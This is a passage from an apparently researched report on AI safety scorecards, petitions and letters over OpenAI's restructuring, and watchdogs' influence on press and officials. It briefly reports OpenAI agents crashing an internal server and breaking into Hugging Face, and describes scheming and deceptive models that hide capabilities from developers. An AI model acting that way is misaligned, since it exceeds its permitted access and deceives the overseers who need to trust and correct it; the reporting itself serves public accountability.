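The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, press reports, the results of public safety tests and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much each indicator within a domain should count. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain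 grades.

| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Index score (maximum 4.3) | SaferAI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | no framework |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no framework |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | no framework |

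The letters are less informative than the numbers, because the institute appears to have rounded every score down. A B- is worth 2.7 on the American scale it uses, so Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+. With ordinary rounding, Anthropic would get a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. OpenAI's apparent fall from a C+ in the previous edition to a C also depends on 0.02 of a point. The report gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in one sentence of the text.

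The ranking of the top four companies is much more robust than their letter grades. Anthropic's grade equals or beats OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's equals or beats Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's beats Meta's. Almost any weighting of the domains would leave these companies in the same order. The weighting matters more for lower-ranked companies. xAI failed on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Without that domain, xAI would be about level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, or slightly ahead.

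Averaging can also hide a serious concern about a company. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, was also the one whose military work the reviewers had criticised. News reports had linked its technology to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so if a reviewer weighted the nine equally, it would make up less than 2% of the overall grade.

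The same arithmetic gives some indicators more influence than others. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators and the information sharing domain has ten, but the two domains count equally. If reviewers weighted the indicators evenly within each domain, each one on frameworks would count two and a half times as much as each one on information sharing. Nobody outside the institute can check whether they did, because it keeps their individual grades confidential. SaferAI's scores are easier to audit, although they come from a single organisation's staff.

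The institute concedes that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It left out companies' protections against model theft because companies rarely disclose them. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It advises Anthropic, for example, to publish its whistleblowing policy.

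Still, a company can't earn a good grade in the Index through paperwork alone. Reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. xAI got a failing grade on current harms largely because of what its product had done. Both judgments depended on journalists or insiders exposing the conduct.

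After coming last in its first appearance, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

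Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators. For example, one measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard for a company that gives its models away. But openness explains only part of Mistral's result. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models, and both got a C- on current harms while Mistral got an F. Mistral had also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, which it could have done while still releasing open models.

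The institute gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by the American and European habit of publishing voluntary policies. Some indicators reflect the institute's own view of what safety requires. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that call and still test its models well.

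The institute publishes the Index twice a year. The first edition, in 2024, graded six companies, gave Anthropic a C and failed Meta, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article. Tegmark said then that the aim was "not to shame anybody". Comparisons between editions need some care. For the 2026 edition, the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous one and added a reviewer and two new indicators, on military use and on responses to serious incidents. A company's grade on current harms could therefore have fallen because the institute asked harder questions.

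### The Seoul tracker and AI Lab Watch

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker is narrower. It found in February 2025 that most signatories had fallen short, but that finding is no longer a good guide to individual companies. xAI, for instance, has since replaced its draft framework with a full one, while Mistral still has none. Stelling and colleagues list five other signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai.

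The Midas Project's tracker grades companies on whether they kept the commitments they signed at Seoul, so it has no basis for criticizing DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign. In the AI Safety Index, reviewers could fail DeepSeek for having no framework, though they gave some companies without frameworks a little credit for having signed safety commitments. Signing could therefore earn a company credit in the Index while exposing it to a charge of breaking its word in the tracker.

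Zach Stein-Perlman graded seven companies for AI Lab Watch, his one-person project. He scored them on actions he thought would reduce extreme risks, and weighted each criterion by its importance and by how much it revealed about a company. He called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". His standards were severe, and no company scored above 8% for its preparations against scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. The best score for preparing to protect models from the most capable state hackers was 5%.

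When the site launched, a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* objected that grading companies on what they do can overlook their incentives. This objection applies to every scorecard here. The commenter wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic looked like the least bad companies by their activities, but that they depended on AI for their survival, unlike a large technology company with other sources of revenue. The Index's indicator for company structure covers part of this concern, but none of the scorecards measures commercial pressure well.

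Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, saying that he might return or hand it to someone else. In June 2026 its page in Reletter's newsletter directory, *AI Lab Watch*, still showed no new issue. His percentages therefore predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause and all of the frontier models released in 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses his record of companies' safety research in its Index and has added later papers, but nobody has taken over his detailed scoring of security and scheming.

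### Where the scorecards agree, and why they differ

SaferAI's researchers and the Index's reviewers both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and xAI last among the five companies that both groups graded. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be, because the scorecards share material, and a mistake in one group's evidence could easily end up in another group's grade. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though its own panel does the scoring. It also relies on Stein-Perlman's records for safety research, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative supported its work on whistleblowing policies.

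The scorecards disagree most clearly over Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI's researchers put Meta ahead by a point, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Index also scores Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues say that Meta's framework describes in more detail how a model could cause a catastrophe and how the company would monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's contains more phrases that leave the company free to decide later. The other two scorecards give credit for work outside the framework. In July 2025, for instance, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities, the highest score of any company, and gave Meta 0%.

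Both results can be right, because Google DeepMind may do more for safety than Meta while promising less in writing. SaferAI's scores are more useful to a lawyer who wants to know what a company can be held to, while someone choosing an employer would learn more from the Index.

The White House study is the only one of these scorecards in which OpenAI came first. Its evidence ended in 2024, and its yes-or-no questions covered subjects that the other scorecards mostly ignore, such as education and tackling "society's greatest challenges". A company that ran many programmes and published a lot on its website could do well without an especially strong plan for dangerous models.

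None of these grades certifies that a particular model is safe to use, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) describes a separate, new tracker that tests the models themselves, comparing how leading ones behave as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences, and open models did worst, so their makers' low grades in the Index probably reflect more than missing paperwork.

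## What can petitions and open letters achieve when few people sign?

Trackers and scorecards usually achieve little unless somebody with power acts on them, and campaigners often use petitions and open letters to prompt such action. The number of signatures is a poor guide to the outcome. *OpenAI: Stop Cutting Corners and Deprioritizing Safety* (2024), a petition on Change.org, had 84 signatures in July 2026. An open letter of March 2023, which asked AI developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. In April 2025, state attorneys general received two letters about OpenAI's restructuring, one from more than 50 California organisations and the other from more than 30 experts. Six months later, OpenAI signed an agreement that contained part of what the signatories wanted.

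### The petition with 84 signatures

The Change.org petition accused OpenAI of drifting from its nonprofit origins, losing the trust of safety staff and breaking its own safety promises. It listed eight things that holding the company accountable "may include", and by late 2026 some of them had happened, at least in part.

| What the petition asked for | Done by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit board made up mostly of leaders in AI safety and civil society | No |
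| A nonprofit fully insulated from the for-profit's financial incentives | No |
| Early access to models for outside auditors | Partly |
| Larger safety and ethics teams, with a veto over releases | Partly |
| A more detailed and more binding Preparedness Framework | Partly |
| Release of former employees from non-disparagement agreements | Mostly |
| More government scrutiny, and no lobbying to weaken regulation | Partly |
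| Clear legal liability for harms | No |

OpenAI acted fastest on the non-disparagement agreements. Within days of the petition, it said it was releasing former employees from them unless the agreements were mutual. But the press had exposed the agreements the week before, which is a much more likely reason for OpenAI's decision.

Auditors had to wait until November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that will study its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups. He also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic, and that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for instance, can't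 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

The petition called for safety staff to have a veto. A committee of the nonprofit's board now has one, but OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but in May 2026 it published a separate, less complete document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners, calls the new document "watered-down". It leaves out, for example, the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability.

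OpenAI has accepted some government scrutiny by agreeing to regular meetings with California's attorney general. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it also asked the state's governor to strengthen SB 53. But by April 2025 it had increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold and hired its first lobbyists to oppose AI bills in California, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. It has not volunteered to accept legal liability, and in November 2026 California sued it over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

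I see no sign that the petition brought any of this about.

It appealed to government agencies, lawmakers, the media and the global public, so nobody in particular had to answer it, and it set no deadline.

More signatures would probably not have helped the 2023 letter. It mainly addressed the developers, and any developer that stopped alone would have fallen behind. Huxiu's Chinese article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) notes that outsiders started the letter and that key people at the leading companies did not take part. Elon Musk signed it and founded a competing developer, xAI, in the same year.

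### OpenAI's first plan, and the law in its way

In 2019, four years after its founding, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors' profits were capped. For Microsoft's first investment, the cap was 100 times the amount it put in. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, who returned five days later. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* recounts that investors then reportedly balked at leaving the nonprofit in control. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

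That December, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would lose control of the business but own shares in the corporation, and would pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

Charity law limited what OpenAI could do. Its founding documents dedicate its assets "irrevocably" to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce such promises. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI operates there, and Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's duties, so most objectors had to persuade one of these two officials. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued, claiming that OpenAI had taken his money and then abandoned its mission.

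California Attorney General Bonta did not need a petition to start investigating OpenAI. By October 2025 his office had been investigating for a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His deputy wrote to OpenAI in December 2024, quoting the clause about its assets. LatinoProsperity, the San Francisco Foundation and other nonprofits first raised concerns with him in January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*. Meta, an OpenAI competitor, had already written to him by then.

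Those nonprofits became the core of a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, which claims more credit than these dates allow. In the press release *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026), it calls itself "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate. The coalition did not start the investigation, though it may well have influenced its course.

### Two letters and a court brief

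On 9 April 2025, more than 50 California organisations asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and halt the restructuring. They mainly wanted the nonprofit to get a fair price for giving up control of one of the world's most valuable private companies. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED that he did not oppose such conversions in general, but wanted OpenAI to account properly for the assets and the process to produce an independent charity. Some nonprofit leaders saw a precedent in the 1990s, when governments regulated the conversion of nonprofit health-care providers into for-profit businesses. OpenAI replied that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work".

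Lawmakers had just rewritten AB 501, a state bill that would have blocked the conversion, as a bill about aircraft liens. The sponsor's office said the subject was too complex to vet in the time available. Gary Marcus, an AI expert and critic of OpenAI, suspected lobbying but offered no proof. That left the attorneys general and the courts as the remaining ways to stop the conversion.

Within days of the petition, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that they accused the company of betraying the mission that had drawn them to work there. A dozen former staff were harder for OpenAI to dismiss than Musk, who is a competitor. The brief had no visible effect on the verdict. In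 May 2026 a jury threw out the lawsuit because Musk had waited too long to bring it (The Sacramento Bee, 2026).

Five of the twelve also signed the Not For Private Gain letter, published on 23 April. Its signatories included nine former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell. Insiders had already signed a public appeal, the Right to Warn letter, in June 2024, but the Not For Private Gain letter went to officials who could block a particular transaction.

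The letter focused more on control than on money. Its signers argued that the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to the public, and would violate it by giving up control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. They asked the attorneys general to halt the restructuring, demand more information and keep the nonprofit in charge. They also gave the attorneys general a reason of their own to object, which was that they would lose most of their power over OpenAI's business once a charity no longer controlled it.

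OpenAI answered that its new structure would resemble those of other AI companies, such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The organisers replied that none of the former employees who had signed worked at Anthropic.

### Why OpenAI changed its plan

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the experts' letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that the decision followed discussions with both attorneys general's offices and with nonprofit groups. Many people welcomed it as a win for public pressure.

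The letters probably helped, but OpenAI had other reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February, two months before either letter, Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which would help fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group's own account of the campaign, mentions this report in a footnote.

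Investors wanted the nonprofit to have less power, but their deadline helped the attorneys general. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, could withdraw $10 billion of its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore needed the officials' consent quickly, so the officials could ask for more in return.

SoftBank's finance chief also responded calmly to the May announcement, saying that "nothing has really changed". Obsolete argued that the new plan kept the appearance of nonprofit control while changing its substance. The old structure legally required the company to put its mission before profit, and OpenAI had not said that the new one would. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the attorneys general insisted on some form of nonprofit control and OpenAI found one its investors could accept.

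### What the October agreement contained

Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a second letter on 12 May, about the revised plan. In August its lead authors joined The Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI in organising the open letter for transparency that eventually drew more than 10,000 signatures. According to Encode (2025), more than 100 prominent people and groups backed it at its launch, including Hinton, Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry. OpenAI served subpoenas on several of its critics.

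OpenAI reached its agreements with California and Delaware at the end of October. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the old structure and the first plan, and the main changes were these:

| | Before | First plan, December 2024 | Agreement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over all management | None | Appoints the company's directors and can block safety and security decisions |
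| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's powers and the terms of the deal |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' ceilings | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office lets the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the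 Attorney General's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. In return, he agreed not to object to the restructuring, on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information.

The parties negotiated in private, so outsiders can't be certain who won which term. Some terms clearly reflect the officials' own concerns. The agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California and commits the company to continue reducing risks to teenagers, neither of which had much to do with the April letters. In September, Bonta and Jennings had written to OpenAI about a 16-year-old's suicide and a murder-suicide, both involving people who had used chatbots. The agreement also commits the company to the OpenAI Charter, a term that a lawyer in Jennings' office called "one of the key concessions". The Charter includes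 a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions is the most likely example of outside influence. OpenAI's May announcement had left this open, critics pressed the issue, and the final agreement settled it partly in their favour. Not For Private Gain says the agreement addressed many of the concerns in its 12 May letter. The safety committee's power to stop a release is weaker evidence of influence, because the committee had held this power since September 2024. The officials preserved it and wrote it into an agreement they could enforce.

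The nonprofit also got a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, more than the $30 billion that the press had reported in January. The coalition had campaigned on this issue, but Musk's offer had already made $30 billion hard to defend, and OpenAI's value had since risen a great deal.

The coalition is still not satisfied. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, two of its leaders complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit had received fair value (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). By one account, the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check. According to California's agreement, however, Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was fair to the nonprofit.

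Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. Both judgments are reasonable. The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, and the public lost its claim to profits above the investors' ceilings. The nonprofit is responsible for caution, but it has a financial reason to favour speed because it will get its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

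The August letter achieved less than the two in April, though far more people signed it. OpenAI must now publish an annual report, but a year later it had still not released the contract that defines the safety committee's approval rights.

### The critics' verdict a year later

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 commitments in the agreements. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met. It called three potentially broken but did not find an outright breach. One of the three was the rule on safety decisions, which it flagged because OpenAI had resumed its tests in July after agents crashed an internal server, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. The eight "presumably met" ratings reflect how little outsiders can see. They don't know, for instance, whether the required meetings with the attorneys general have taken place.

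The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and names no author. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that had campaigned against the deal being graded, almost certainly wrote it. The report card quotes a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May 2026, which said that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". The coalition's press release about its own letter to Bonta that month uses almost the same words.

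Some of their evidence is strong. Only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors serve solely on its board. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras. According to the report card, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders own shares in Cerebras.

But the report card overstates its case. It says that OpenAI added the second independent director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, "at the last minute", although he joined about six weeks before the deadline. It also says that the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but the agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit whatever people and resources it reasonably needs, and does not mention staff for the committee.

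It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that the word "safely" was gone from the mission statement on OpenAI's tax form. But the agreement binds OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

Musk lost his lawsuit, but it gave these critics some of their best material, including evidence about Altman's investments. It also produced the best evidence that the safety committee does something. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. He said he met no resistance. In the published extract, he did not say when this happened, so the delays may predate the agreement.

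### Why a thousand insiders got less

The restructuring letters went to officials with legal power, made specific requests, carried the names of experts and former insiders, and arrived while a decision was pending. We can't tell from a single case which of these advantages mattered most, but a petition from July 2026 had only some of them.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

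It would be hard to find better-informed signatories. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the petition appeared only days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it publicly, which gave it weight but also meant it put little pressure on either company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came out against it, and other critics suspected AI companies of using regulation to their own advantage, according to Huxiu.

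Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* suggested that the signatories must have known the petition was futile, given the federal government's record. That pessimism looked justified at first. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, which went much further than the petition. But Trump administration officials were resisting any move to rein in AI development, The National reported. They had also just won unanimous support from the G20 countries for guidelines that favoured lighter regulation.

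The federal government has far more power than a state attorney general, but it had no decision to make about the petition and no duty to answer it. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI could not safely complete its restructuring until two officials had agreed not to object. Reaching officials while they have such a decision to make seems to matter more than whether the subject is in the news.

EyesOnOpenAI tried to repeat its approach in July 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. It asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks in its unusual structure. The commission has legal power over share sales, the request was specific, and the timing was good. But Aguilar and Bracy acknowledge that the commission was proposing to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies. Bonta, by contrast, was already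 investigating OpenAI when the coalition first wrote to him.

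## How do journalists and officials use what watchdogs find?

Two ideas from the 1980s help explain why busy reporters and officials so often rely on very small groups to tell them what to look at.

### Fire alarms and information subsidies

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time checking on federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine agencies, and acts when somebody complains.

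McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms. A patrol misses whatever falls outside its sample, and much of what it examines doesn't bother any voter. Someone who raises an alarm has already done the searching at their own expense, and the legislator gets credit for helping. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms were useful when a law was vague, because a complaint about a particular case gave Congress a chance to say what it had meant.

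Their theory was about Congress and agencies, but California is in a similar position with SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Verification is patrol work, and Ziosi says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For now, outsiders who read system cards do some of the checking for free.

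SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. But it provides no such channel for someone who suspects that a company has broken its own framework without causing an incident, which is the kind of violation watchdogs usually find.

The model has two weaknesses here. People can't raise an alarm about something they can't see, and officials have to decide which alarms are real. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins addressed the second problem in 1994, arguing that legislators learn from an alarm only under certain conditions, for example if the person raising it would be penalized for lying. A watchdog that gets a case wrong risks little except its reputation. Its best substitute for a penalty is to link to the documents, so that officials can check the claim quickly.

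The other idea comes from the communication scholar Oscar Gandy's *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). Information takes time and money to get, so anyone who wants to influence a decision can save the people involved some of both by handing them ready-to-use research. Gandy called this an information subsidy. It can go straight to an official or reach the official through a journalist, as news. Gandy thought the second route was often more effective because readers trust a news story more than a press release and may not notice who did the research.

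Gandy was worried about large corporations and government departments, which can afford to subsidise the press all year round. AI companies do this with launch events, benchmark charts and briefings. A watchdog competes by offering something the companies don't, such as a comparison between a system card and a promise made a year earlier. A reporter on a deadline probably doesn't have time to make that comparison, but can check one that somebody else has made.

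### The OpenAI Files

The clearest example of an information subsidy in this field is the OpenAI Files, an online archive that The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published on 18 June 2025. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project led the work. The archive covers OpenAI's restructuring, the integrity of its chief executive, its record on safety and transparency, and its leaders' conflicts of interest. The two groups said they had taken no money or help from Elon Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors.

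Very little in it was new. The compilers drew on court filings, corporate disclosures, open letters, years of press reports and statements by former employees who objected to the restructuring. They put all of this in one place, sorted it by subject and linked each claim to its source. For instance, they listed Sam Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI or might benefit from its success. A reporter could have assembled such a list from older articles, but it would have taken days.

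The Verge, TechCrunch and Fortune all covered the archive within days, though The Verge noted that other outlets had already published much of the material. Newspapers could still report on it because two watchdogs publishing a dossier on OpenAI was a new event, unlike a conflict of interest revealed in 2023.

Journalists who rely on an archive like this also adopt its compilers' choices about what to include. The compilers set out to document concerns, so the archive says much more about the promises OpenAI broke than about those it kept. The overall picture could be too harsh even if every item is accurate. Reporters can use the links to check what is in the archive, but the links don't show what the compilers left out.

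The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring at the time, and the archive dealt with the same questions. The public record doesn't show whether either attorney general used the archive.

### How 60 British parliamentarians came to write to Google

News of Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached lawmakers less directly, through the press and then a campaign group. Google published the system card on 16 April 2025, 22 days after it released the model, and a fuller report on 28 April.

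On 29 August, TIME reported that 60 members of the British Parliament had signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. They came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. They accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, which the British government had helped broker, and said that the delay set "a dangerous precedent".

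PauseAI UK, the British branch of a group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, organised and released the letter. In June it had already protested about the same report outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI deserves most of the credit for turning a complaint in the trade press into a political one, but it did not discover that the report was missing.

It also asked the politicians for much less than it wants itself, as the letter contained nothing in favour of a pause. The letter's requests were for Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who test each model. The first request was a response to Google's excuse that its March release did not need a model card yet because the company had labelled it "experimental".

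The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed in 2006 that lobbyists rarely change a legislator's mind, and often work by supplying research and drafting to legislators who already agree with them but lack the time to act. A member of Parliament who was uneasy about AI would otherwise have had to learn what a model card was, find the Seoul text and compare the dates. PauseAI had already done that work, so the member only had to sign.

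Support that is easy to give also carries less weight. The 60 members who signed the letter were a small fraction of the roughly 1,450 in the two Houses, and they wrote as individuals. A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and publish findings, but a letter like this doesn't oblige anyone to act. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. The letter mainly led to another news story, which this time featured a former defence secretary.

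### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 let watchdogs bring reporters alleged violations of law, which make better stories than broken promises. On 10 February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan wrote that the case might become the first test of the law.

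The dispute is about a condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The framework ties several safeguards to that rating. Some protect against misuse by customers who want help with an attack, and others against misalignment, where a model deceives its developers, hides what it can do or otherwise works against their intentions. Fortune (2026) later described the disputed requirement as safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale.

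OpenAI had safeguards of the first kind. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers, explains that the company trained the model to refuse requests such as stealing credentials, and that automated monitors send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. In the system card, OpenAI describes training the model not to destroy users' data. The Midas Project complained that the safeguards against a deceptive model were missing.

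OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed the safeguards. In the system card, it said the framework requires them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the card was meant to clarify it.

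The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped public rankings for completing tasks alone. OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. If so, its defence depends on a condition that it added in the system card and can't measure well.

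The outside readers who went through the documents mostly sided with the watchdog. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The magazine Model Republic reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agreed, and that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. None of these readers is neutral. Encode had campaigned for SB 53, Adler is a public critic of his former employer, and Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project. Still, they gave reasons that anyone can check, and OpenAI conceded a good part of the argument by using the word "ambiguous".

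A court might see it differently. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but it is an open question whether they would do the same with a safety framework. SB 53 also makes an exception for misleading statements about compliance that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

A representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. McCubbins and Schwartz expected an alarm to be useful in this situation, where the rule is vague and the complaint is specific, but the official in charge has never said publicly what the rule means.

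The story also shows what can go wrong with an information subsidy. Nolan had asked OpenAI for comment and quoted it at length, so the reporting was sound, but the first version used the watchdog's framing. Fortune changed the headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher up. The page's address still contains the words "openai violated californias ai safety law".

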